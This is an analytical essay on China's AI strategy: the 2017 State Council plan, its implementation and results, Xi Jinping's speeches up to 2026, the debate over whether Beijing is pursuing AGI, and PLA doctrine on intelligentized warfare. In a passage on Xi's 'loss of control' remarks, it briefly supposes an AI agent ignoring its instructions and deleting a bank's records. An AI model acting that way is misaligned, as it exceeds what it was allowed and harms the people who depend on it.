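The dates also count against the idea that AlphaGo's victories prompted the plan. Ke Jie lost six weeks before the State Council finished the plan on 8 July 2017, which is too late to have prompted it. Lee Sedol's defeat came early enough, but Chinese officials and companies were already promoting AI by then. Guangdong province had published a plan for intelligent manufacturing the month before his match. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) counts 20 AI plans that 14 provinces issued in 2015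 and 2016. The head of the search company Baidu was calling for a national "China Brain" project as early as 2015, according to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017). Leading Chinese researchers describe the national plan as running from 2015 to 2030, according to Synced (2020).

AlphaGo probably won more political support for work that had already begun. The clearest sign of its influence comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), where Kania reports that Lee's defeat led to high-level seminars.

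The plan's technical content has a Chinese source, *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), which proposed a research agenda covering big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media computing, combinations of human and machine intelligence, and autonomous systems. The State Council's goals for 2020 list the same five subjects in nearly the same words. Pan Yunhe, a senior engineer, later chaired the committee that advised the government on carrying out the plan.

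American policy had some influence too. In October 2016 the Obama administration published a national strategy for AI research, one of its three reports on AI. The State Council wrote the following summer that the major developed countries were rushing out AI plans to strengthen their competitiveness and security. It named no country, but the description fits the American reports. Gregory Allen, who met Chinese officials on four trips in 2018, writes in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that Chinese government bodies routinely translate and study such documents. Beijing had already issued a three-year AI action plan in May 2016, so the American reports do not explain why it took up AI, though they help to explain why the State Council described AI as an international contest.

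Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) argue in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* that the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. The 2017 plan links AI to almost every other major science programme and gives the ministry a new office to run it.

### Competition, growth and control

The State Council begins with China's "strategic situation", calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and a strategic technology that will lead in the future. It says other major countries want to seize the initiative in a new round of scientific competition. The Chinese word translated here as "initiative", *zhudaoquan*, can also mean the dominant position. Foreigners soon attributed much the same ambition to China. The State Council concludes that China must take the strategic initiative itself, partly to protect national security.

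The plan's first paragraph also gives the aim of building a "first-mover advantage", which is a far weaker idea than a decisive strategic advantage. In business, the term means the benefit of entering a market early, when a company can win customers, patents and skilled staff before its competitors arrive. Such a lead can be valuable for years, but it doesn't stop competitors from entering, and many first movers have lost it.

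The aim was also odd for a country that admitted it was behind. The State Council noted that China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition. But it listed serious weaknesses, including in basic theory, core algorithms and advanced chips, and a shortage of top researchers. China could move first only in areas where nobody had yet established a lead. According to Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), Chinese planners thought the foreign lead in existing chip designs was too large to close, so they bet on new types of processor, hoping to "make a sharp turn to overtake".

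The passage on growth calls AI a "new engine of economic development". With China's economy slowing and its population ageing, the State Council hoped AI would raise productivity, create new industries and improve health care and pensions. It expected economic strength to add to the country's overall power.

The Chinese government also wanted more power over its own population. The plan said AI could detect changes in how groups of people think and feel, warn officials of trouble and play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. Later passages call for video analysis, biometric identification and new products for the police. For a government that fears unrest, this was a more immediate use of AI than using it against other states, which foreign debates about AI and national power tend to focus on.

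### The three stages

The State Council set goals for China's position in the world and for the size of its AI industry:

| Year | Position in the world | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries overall | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
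| 2030 | World-leading, and the primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

The 2030 goal is less clear in Chinese than in English. The translators use "primary" for *zhuyao*, but "major" for the same word when the State Council refers to the world's major developed countries. Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could mean "a major centre" as well as "the primary centre". The same sentence of the plan calls for world-leading theories, technologies and applications, so the goal is ambitious on either reading, but it doesn't require other countries to fall far behind.

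The plan's financial targets were modest, despite the fast growth they required. The core AI industry would have to grow by about 21% a year to go from 150 billion to 1 trillion yuan in ten years, but 1 trillion yuan was only a little over 1% of China's economic output in 2017. Including related industries, the 2030 target was about $1.6 trillion, whereas the consulting firm PwC expected AI to add $7 trillion to the Chinese economy by then. The two figures measure different things, but the State Council clearly wasn't planning for China to outgrow the rest of the world through AI.

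### Defence in a plan about almost everything

The plan has a short section on military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. In it, the State Council asks universities, companies and the defence industry to coordinate regularly. It wants AI to support command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction", which Kania interprets as war-gaming and simulation. It also wants the defence sector to adopt new AI technology quickly, and military AI to be put to civilian use. Elsewhere, the plan lists defence among the fields where AI should be widely used by 2025.

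The plan's section on military-civil fusion is about 160 words long in English. Its chapter, "Focus Tasks", has 6,704 words according to MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), so military-civil fusion takes up about one word in 40. Most of the rest of the chapter covers research and industry, including parcel sorting, smart fisheries and robots for polar exploration. A long part on society covers online teaching, surgical robots, care for the elderly, software to help judges analyse cases, and pollution monitoring.

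The State Council also gives more than twice as much space to law, ethics and safety as to military-civil fusion. It asks officials to work out who is liable when an AI system causes harm, protect privacy, write ethical codes for developers and make companies accountable for their designs. It calls for retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI and for international cooperation on common dangers.

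Word counts are a poor measure of importance, because a public document addressed to mayors and university presidents is unlikely to explain new weapons, and the PLA could write its own plans in secret. Three PLA organisations belonged to the office that carried out the 2017 plan, according to Triolo and Goodrich. Still, the count shows that the published plan can't be used as evidence that China's AI policy was mainly military.

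### No winning breakthrough

The State Council doesn't claim in the plan that a single breakthrough would decide the contest. It doesn't treat human-level AI as the end of the competition or predict that the first country to reach it would keep its lead. It also doesn't suggest that AI could neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent.

Some passages come closer to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The State Council calls AI a "disruptive technology" and expects one advance to trigger others. It wants basic research that might change the whole direction of the field, including systems combining people and machines whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But the plan lists this as one research topic among many and attaches no special strategic consequence to it. The State Council expects progress on many fronts over 13 years, with several countries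 still competing.

The plan's omission of superintelligence is limited evidence about what Chinese leaders privately believed. Even if they had thought about superintelligence, they had little reason to discuss it in instructions to provincial officials. Language models were also far weaker in 2017 than they are now, and few governments were planning for AGI.

### How the plan worked in practice

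China's State Council asks every province and ministry to "carefully implement" *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) in a cover notice that appears in another English version of the plan. It doesn't give them a total budget, and it says that public money should guide investment and the market should play the dominant part.

Matt Sheehan, writing for MacroPolo, contrasts the AI plan with China's high-speed railway. Central officials designed the rail network, state companies did most of the building, and the government spent about $360 billion on 13,670 miles of track in a decade. Sheehan thinks the AI plan works more like a wish list. The central government names hundreds of technologies it would like, and local officials try to supply some of them because success may help them win promotion. They can offer subsidies, buy products or set up trial projects.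 A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund, and a district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people.

Zeng found that provinces often repackaged existing AI plans as responses to Beijing. All 14 provinces that had issued AI plans before the national plan issued more afterwards.

Allen reports that at least two regional governments each committed 100 billion yuan to AI. Together, these promises exceeded the State Council's target for the entire core industry in 2020, so they probably show local enthusiasm better than actual spending. Allen puts total government spending on AI in the tens of billions of dollars, though Beijing doesn't publish a figure.

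Ministries turned the broad goals into specific ones. The industry ministry's action plan, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), set targets for 2020 such as 96% accuracy in Chinese speech recognition and over 85% in translation between Chinese and English. It also called for an AI chip that could perform 128 trillion operations a second at a standard level of precision. Nvidia had announced a chip nearly that fast in 2017, so the ministry was giving Chinese companies three years to match what an American company could already do.

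The government also chose a "national team" of companies to lead particular fields. It assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech recognition to iFlytek. Triolo and Goodrich point out that all four were already working on these projects and that officials seemed keen to take credit for them.

### What foreign readers made of it

The most alarmed readers treated the plan as a declaration of hostility, as in Axios' headline *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). An article from NDU Press (2019), the American National Defense University's publisher, said that Xi had committed China to becoming the dominant AI power by 2030. The plan's own wording is milder. The State Council wants China to lead the world, but it also invites foreign companies to open AI research centres in China and never names the United States.

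Even the plan's translators disagreed about its emphasis. Rogier Creemers wrote that it should not be seen merely as a ploy for world domination, because Chinese officials were mainly trying to solve problems at home (Creemers et al.). He also said it was "not a moonshot", because unlike the Apollo programme, which had one clear objective, the plan had hundreds and gave few details of how to achieve them.

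Kania, another of the translators, put more weight on rivalry. She argued that China hoped to surpass the United States and that the PLA expected AI to change how wars are fought. The plan's opening section and its 2030 goal reasonably support her first claim. Her evidence about the PLA's expectations comes mostly from officers' speeches and military journals, and she notes that the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy. When she writes that the PLA wants a "decisive edge", she means superiority in particular technologies, not a decisive strategic advantage.

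Triolo and Goodrich thought the government was taking advantage of a boom that private companies had started. They dismissed reports that China had already overtaken the United States, pointing to China's shortages of advanced chips and qualified teachers. Yet even they described the plan in a table as a roadmap for China "to dominate" the AI sector by 2030, which is stronger wording than anything in the State Council's text.

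Allen concluded from his meetings and from official speeches that China's leaders saw leadership in AI as critical to both military and economic power. This inference goes beyond the plan's text, but his access to officials makes it well informed. In one place, though, he reads the plan too narrowly to support that view. He writes in his CNAS report that the plan identifies AI as a historic opportunity for leapfrog technologies in national security. In the sentence he refers to, the State Council hopes for leapfrog development of the country as a whole and mentions national security alongside economic and social development.

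Zeng disagrees with the alarmed readers and argues that geopolitics is largely irrelevant to China's AI development. His evidence that local officials wanted money and growth is persuasive, but those officials didn't write the national plan, which puts international competition near the beginning. Creemers, Triolo and Goodrich describe the plan's priorities and machinery best, while Kania and Allen are right that the people who wrote it also cared about China's power relative to other states.

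### Results in 2020 and 2025

One of the plan's goals for 2020 was for China's AI industry to join the international "first echelon". In July 2018 Xue Lan of Tsinghua University presented a study that placed China there already, in a race of "two giants" with the United States. China ranked first for AI papers, patents and venture capital, and second for companies and skilled people. Xue sat on the plan's advisory committee, so he was hardly neutral, but Allen agreed with the conclusion and added that more than half of China's AI papers had foreign co-authors.

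By 2020, China had at best partly met its broader goal of drawing level with the most advanced countries, because it had not shown that it could manufacture advanced AI chips by itself. Huawei's Ascend 910, released in 2019, showed that China could design one. The chip had twice the performance that the industry ministry had asked for, though it used somewhat more power than the target allowed. But Huawei relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make it, and American restrictions cut off that supply in 2020.

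The financial targets are harder to check because the State Council never defined the "core" industry. A speech-recognition company presumably counts, but it is less clear whether a camera maker that adds AI to its products does. The industry ministry reported that the core industry had reached 500 billion yuan by mid-2023, which would put it past the 2025 target two years early. But the ministry is also responsible for promoting the industry, so it has some reason to count generously.

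By 2025 China had also met the goal of leading in some technologies, most visibly open-weight models, but it was behind in AI chips and in the most capable models overall. *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance*, an article in The Strategist on Beijing's latest five-year plan, still puts the United States ahead in frontier research.

The State Council hoped AI would become the "main driving force" of China's industrial upgrading by 2025, but it is not clear that it did. The East Asian Institute's *China's AI takes off* (2026) reports that AI has moved from trials to use across the economy. But the official share of larger manufacturers using AI in 2026 was only a little over 30%, and a company can use AI well before it depends on it for growth.

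The record on regulation is better. The State Council wanted a first set of AI laws and safety assessments by 2025, and by then Beijing had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, but no comprehensive AI law. Singer and Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that policy since 2017 has alternated between promoting growth and tightening control, depending on how strong China's leaders thought the country's technology and economy were.

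It is hard to say how much of this success the plan caused. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, asks how anyone would know whether Beijing's newer AI programme had worked, and the same question applies to the 2017 plan. In 2017 Triolo and Graham Webster predicted that private companies would make China a leader in several uses of AI by 2030 with or without a government plan. DeepSeek fits that prediction well. A hedge fund manager founded it in 2023, and it was never on the original national team. Alibaba was on that team and now makes some of the world's most popular open-weight language models, but the government had picked it to work on smart cities.

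## How do China's leaders see AI now?

In several major speeches since the State Council issued the 2017 plan, Xi Jinping has described AI mainly as a way to make China more productive, and partly as a field of rivalry with other countries. He does not present it as a route to dominance in any of them. Analysts disagree about how much the speeches reveal, and especially about whether Beijing wants to build AGI before the United States does.

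### The Politburo sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party, regularly invites an expert to lecture on a single subject. Xi then gives a speech, and state media publish a summary from which lower officials learn what the leadership wants. The Politburo held such sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025.

In 2018 Xi called AI an "important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology, according to a summary translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). He said AI was influencing the structure of international politics, and he wanted China to control the most important technologies itself. He clearly saw a rivalry, but most of the summary concerns the economy and public services. China's period of very fast growth was over, and Xi hoped AI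 would raise productivity and create new industries. He also listed uses in schools, hospitals, elder care and policing.

At the Politburo's 2025 study session on AI, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi said China had to seize a critical moment and "win superiority in the field of AI" (*At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025). He admitted that China was behind in some areas and told it to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software. He also wanted AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications", and cited China's large market and wide range of industries as advantages.

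The phrase about superiority, *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi*, is the closest Xi comes in these speeches to the language of decisive advantage. *Xianji* is a favourable moment to act before others do. Some translators render it as "decisive opportunity", where "decisive" describes the moment, not the size of the lead. *Youshi* can mean an advantage of any size, and a company could use the same words about its share of the phone market.

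The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* summed up Xi's message as treating AI "more like electricity than nuclear weapons". The comparison does not appear in the official summary, but it fits his emphasis on everyday uses.

Xi also warned in 2025 of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of specialist responses, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, say that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". They add that Xi did not say which risks he meant.

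### AI Plus and the new five-year plan

In August 2025 the State Council issued its AI Plus programme, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products and government. The State Council expects AI to bring a "revolutionary leap in productive forces". It wants adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China to have an "intelligent economy" by 2035. These targets measure how widely people use AI, and none sets a level of capability that China must reach before the United States.

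The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 combines the economic aim with more rivalry. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that the plan gives priority to progress at the frontiers of science and technology, including AI. The party's Central Committee used competitive language in its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, calling on China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry, but the aim was to lead in using AI.

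The plan also mentions embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world through robots or self-driving cars. According to American Affairs, Chinese supporters of embodied AI tend to doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and think machines will get there by learning from the physical world. A government could therefore use the same money to pay for better factory robots and support one possible path to AGI, which makes it hard to infer Beijing's aim from the projects it funds.

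### Xi's speeches of 2026

On 20 January 2026 Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*. He was speaking to ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and Xinhua's *Xi stresses securing good start for new five-year plan* (2026) shows that his subject was the new five-year plan as a whole.

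TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* reports that Xi compared AI to the industrial revolution and the early internet. Both changed the whole economy, and many countries eventually shared in them. But the industrial revolution also let foreign powers defeat China repeatedly in the nineteenth century, so the comparison may be a warning about falling behind. Xi called for a "whole-of-nation" effort to overcome technical bottlenecks, but he also told provincial governments not to spend recklessly. Earlier spending had left some national data centres with unused computing power. Xi would probably worry less about waste if he expected AGI to decide the contest between nations within a few years.

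In July 2026 Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the government published the full text. His earlier speeches on AI had mostly reached the public as summaries. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called AI a "new engine of world economic growth" and said it should be a trusted tool for humanity. He put the value of China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more. If he was counting the same industries as the 2017 plan, China has reached the plan's 2030 target about four years early.

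The speech was also about rivalry. Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security too far. American chip controls are the obvious example, though he did not name the United States as the target of either remark. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Ng and Chan report that 29 countries had signed an agreement with China to set it up.

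Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) describes Xi as vowing to challenge American dominance through open-source models. The text of Xi's remarks contains no such vow, though the interpretation is reasonable. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that cheap open models give China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Such dependence would give China some power over those countries, but well short of a decisive strategic advantage, because they could switch to another supplier.

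Xi also called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS says this was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. He had raised the same danger about new technologies in general at a Politburo session in January (CSIS, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*). Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Chinese officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, but take it more seriously now that the models are close to the frontier.

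Xi's concern about losing control of AI does not necessarily mean he now expects superintelligence, because less capable systems can also get out of control. For example, an AI agent could ignore its instructions and delete a bank's records. Arcesati thinks it is still unclear whether China's leaders share the specific worries of AI safety researchers abroad.

### The dispute over whether Beijing wants AGI

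In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that there was no sign of China racing towards AGI. They said that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that the country's leaders have not made it a national target. They found no Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. They think the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

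Loke had also suggested after the April 2025 session that Beijing believed it could win its competition with the United States through AI adoption, without winning a race to AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

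The opposing case came a month after the Wire China article, in Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. It presents frontier research and adoption as two halves of one strategy. Adoption brings growth and public support, while research might eventually give China AGI under its own control. Its best evidence comes from institutions with AGI in their names or instructions:

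- In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.
- In 2023 the city government promised to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI".
- In April 2025 Shanghai invited work on several branches of AGI, including embodied and brain-inspired AI.

These examples show that parts of the Chinese state are funding research they call AGI, but not that AGI is central to national strategy. The Jamestown article relies heavily on AI Plus for that claim, but the passages it quotes from the programme are about scientific models, AI agents and companies built around AI, and don't mention AGI.

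Some of the confusion comes from the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either human-level AI or AI that does many jobs instead of one. The Politburo used the term in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, a ChinaTalk essay from early 2025 written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, reports that a People's Daily article soon explained the term as AI with many uses. The essay adds that the industry ministry then included "AGI" in a round of funding along with the metaverse and humanoid robots. The AGI projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters about 100 times as large.

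China's interest in AI extends beyond applications, according to Helen Toner of CSET. She told NBC News in October 2025 that "some Chinese researchers and some parts of the Chinese government" have long been interested in AGI and superintelligence (*China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*). But she said this interest came mainly from smaller start-ups such as DeepSeek. Six months earlier, she had been struck that the Politburo summary did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even language models. The Politburo's lecturer that day, Zheng Nanning, specialised in computer vision, which had been at the centre of AI research a decade before.

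CNAS returned to the question in an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes. The report examines four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that no single one is enough. Stokes describes Beijing's approach as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

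This conclusion fits the evidence better than either 2025 headline. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that the leadership has announced no AGI project, and Jamestown is right that some officials are funding research towards AGI. ChinaTalk thought its sceptic had the stronger case overall, and pointed out that anyone asking the question assumes China has a single view.

Beijing might also fear an American AGI without expecting to build its own soon. Paul Triolo, who helped translate the 2017 plan, wrote after the April 2025 session that Chinese leaders increasingly sensed that the United States intended to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage over China. He quotes no leader saying so, but he has followed Chinese technology policy for many years. If he is right, Chinese leaders take seriously the possibility that the United States is seeking such an advantage, whether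 or not they think it would succeed.

### Chinese scholars on the American bet

Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University who often meets Chinese economic and foreign policy officials, doubts the American theory that AI could give one country a decisive advantage. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay from September 2025, he writes that Americans pursue AI as Daoists once pursued immortality. He says they expect large models to reach a sudden "singularity", after which the winner could crush everyone else as an advanced civilisation crushes a primitive one. Di thinks this moment may never arrive, and he expects the American AI boom to end like the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s.

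Di compares Chinese AI to a skilled craftsman who keeps getting better at particular jobs in mines, ports and hospitals. He still wants China to win the rivalry, but by gaining customers and data. He thinks the state should use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to spread cheap Chinese AI abroad, even at a loss, with what he calls a "land-grabbing" mentality. He compares this to Mao Zedong's strategy of winning the countryside first and then surrounding the cities. Di expressed his doubts about the technology before the rapid progress of 2026, which may have changed some minds in Beijing.

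Other Chinese experts are closer to the American view. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. Zhu Songchun, who runs the state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, wants to reach AGI by a different route, arguing that China will always be a follower if it copies American methods.

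### What each kind of evidence can show

Speeches are good evidence of what Xi wants officials to do but weaker evidence of what he believes, because he chooses his words for an audience. Statements by Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who founded the AI company Zhipu, show how much an audience can matter. In the party journal *Qiushi* in May 2025, he advised China to follow American inventions quickly and make them cheaper. But when speaking for Zhipu, he has talked about research into superintelligence and aiming to "lead the world".

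In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees the party's science policy, said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". A government that was racing its rivals might say the same to calm them. But if officials wanted something other than applications, repeatedly instructing every province to focus on them would lead the provinces to spend money on the wrong things.

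China's AI budgets suggest that it isn't pursuing a national AGI project, and budgets are harder to fake than statements. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of AI finance over five years, or about $28 billion a year, which also covers robots, new materials and biological manufacturing. Alibaba's three-year plan comes to about $17.5 billion a year. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, about 14 times the two Chinese figures combined. This comparison leaves out other Chinese companies, and the American money is private, so that spending reflects what American technology companies expect more than what the US government expects.

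Low spending could also reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of interest, so how China uses the chips it has is better evidence. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters. But their owners spread them across many small sites and left some underused. A government set on reaching AGI first would have had good reason to bring them together.

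China's chip policy has several possible explanations. A $47 billion state fund for the chip industry would help an AGI project, but it would also help China make phones, cars and missiles when American sanctions block its access to foreign chips. Xi's emphasis on Chinese-made chips suggests he is planning for a long competition. If he expected AGI in two years, he would have more reason to buy as many foreign chips as possible, because new factories would come too late.

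China could still have a secret AGI project. The Politburo can discuss things it does not publish, and outsiders could easily miss a small research team or a stolen model. A giant data centre would be harder to hide because satellites can photograph it. China's habit of releasing its best models also counts against a hidden bid for decisive advantage, since a state that expected a model to give it power over every rival would have little reason to let those rivals download it. But private companies make most of these releases, and a country that is behind may gain more from openness than it loses.

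The heads of Chinese AI companies are the most open about wanting AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's chief executive called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, devoted a speech to superintelligence, which ChinaTalk (2025) describes as a first for a major Chinese technology company. Wu argued for AGI on commercial grounds, saying that wages make up half of the world's output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Such statements show what founders want, or what they think will attract staff and investors.

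Xi and Premier Li Qiang have both met Liang, but the most prominent seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware makers such as Huawei. The government has also been willing to slow companies down. Baidu showed its first chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to allow its public release.

### Beijing's reply to Amodei

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown in AI and tighter limits on China's access to chips. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry had recently accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", in reply to American claims that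 Chinese companies were distilling American models.

The Global Times, a state-run tabloid, went further and called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve American hegemony, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The tabloid also argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. It is often harsher than Chinese diplomats, so its editorials are a poor guide to what Xi thinks.

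None of these replies discussed whether the leader in AI could dominate everyone else. Beijing objected to the proposed limits on China, as it would have done whether or not it expected AGI soon. It did not dismiss the dangers Amodei described, and the head of the Ministry of State Security had called in a recent article for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. A chokepoint is a serious vulnerability, but it gives the other side far less power than a decisive strategic advantage would.

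### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, important infrastructure or central government work.

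The draft does not restrict most ordinary uses. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it covers running a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' access to one through a programming interface, which gives them no copy of the model. It also exempts technology that is already public. Companies could therefore keep selling access to Chinese models, and nobody would have to withdraw weights already released.

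The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Still, governments usually restrict exports only of technology that others want. Chinese analysts told the Global Times that China used to rely on importing technology and now exports it as well. The draft focuses on keeping other countries from taking technology China already has, while the 2017 plan focused on catching up.

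The rest of the list suggests ordinary economic rivalry. It includes 12 technologies for solar power, an industry that China already leads and that nobody expects to overturn the nuclear balance. The ban on models trained on sensitive data also has a simple explanation, because anyone who obtained such a model might extract secrets from it.

In early 2025 ChinaTalk suggested two signs of a real change of view: a new tone in official statements and a radical concentration of money and chips. The draft controls and Xi's warnings about loss of control are a change of tone, though mainly towards caution and secrecy. The draft controls would not put any chips or money into a central AGI project.

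## What does China's military expect from AI?

Xi Jinping leads both the Communist Party and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). PLA officers expect AI to bring what they call intelligentized warfare, in which AI shapes command, weapons and operations. Some hope it will let them overtake the United States. Most of what the PLA has publicly asked companies to build would help it find targets and make decisions faster, which falls far short of the power to dominate every rival.

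### From machines to networks to AI

Chinese strategists divide military modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation gives an army tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatisation connects them, so that a satellite can spot a ship and pass its position to a missile crew. Intelligentisation adds AI to interpret what the sensors find and help commanders decide what to do.

The third stage partly addresses a problem that the second one caused. Kania explains in *Battlefield Singularity* that as the PLA connected more of its equipment, it had trouble processing and using all the data. AI might do this work at machine speed.

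The PLA also wants AI to help it find an enemy's weak points. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes a doctrine called system destruction warfare, which aims to paralyse an opponent by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that its forces depend on. Such strikes can make a fleet much less dangerous without sinking any ships, because the fleet can no longer find its targets.

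The PLA drew much of its inspiration for military AI from the United States. Its researchers closely followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy of the mid-2010s that relied on AI and robotics to renew America's military lead. They also studied Deep Green, an earlier American project to build software that could predict the results of a commander's options. In January 2016, two months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Pang Hongliang wrote in the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, that an intelligentized military revolution was beginning.

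AlphaGo's victory persuaded influential PLA strategists that a machine could help plan a war. One commentary that Kania quotes compares the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. But Go players see the whole board and the rules never change, while armies hide their forces and deceive each other.

Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentisation at the party congress in October 2017. China's defence white paper of July 2019 said that war was becoming informatised and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It also admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanising and still lagged far behind the world's leading armed forces. In 2020 the party's leaders told the PLA to pursue mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation together.

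According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, the Pentagon says China expects the next revolution in military affairs to come when armed forces fully integrate AI and related technologies. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, dates the Pentagon's assessment to 23 December 2025.

### Overtaking on the bend

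"Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" warned Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, in Kania's translation. He urged the PLA to use disruptive technology for *wandao chaoche*, or overtaking on a bend. A slower car can't pass a faster one on a straight road, but its driver may get ahead by handling a bend better. Chinese chip planners used the same image.

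By this argument, China doesn't have to match everything the United States has built. American forces have decades of experience with aircraft carriers, submarines and stealth aircraft. If AI changes how wars are won, some of that investment will lose value and the two sides will be more evenly matched. Kania suggests, for example, that the PLA might overwhelm a carrier's defences with swarms of drones. The carrier's escorts carry a limited number of missiles, and enough cheap drones could use them up.

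The PLA's interest in AI comes from fear as well as ambition. It fell behind in the information revolution of the late twentieth century, and its strategists worry about another "generational gap". Since the 1990s, the PLA had concentrated on weapons that exploit American vulnerabilities. Kania thought AI might mark a change of strategy, in which China would compete to innovate where the United States had no firm lead.

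The overtaking argument has only limited historical support. Soviet officers were the first to see how information technology could transform war, and they worked out how to link sensors to long-range weapons. This did not put the Soviet Union ahead, because the United States had better technology. Kania believed that the PLA had both the ideas and the necessary technology. China's shortage of advanced chips weakens that claim for the largest models, but less so for drone navigation software, which needs far less computing power.

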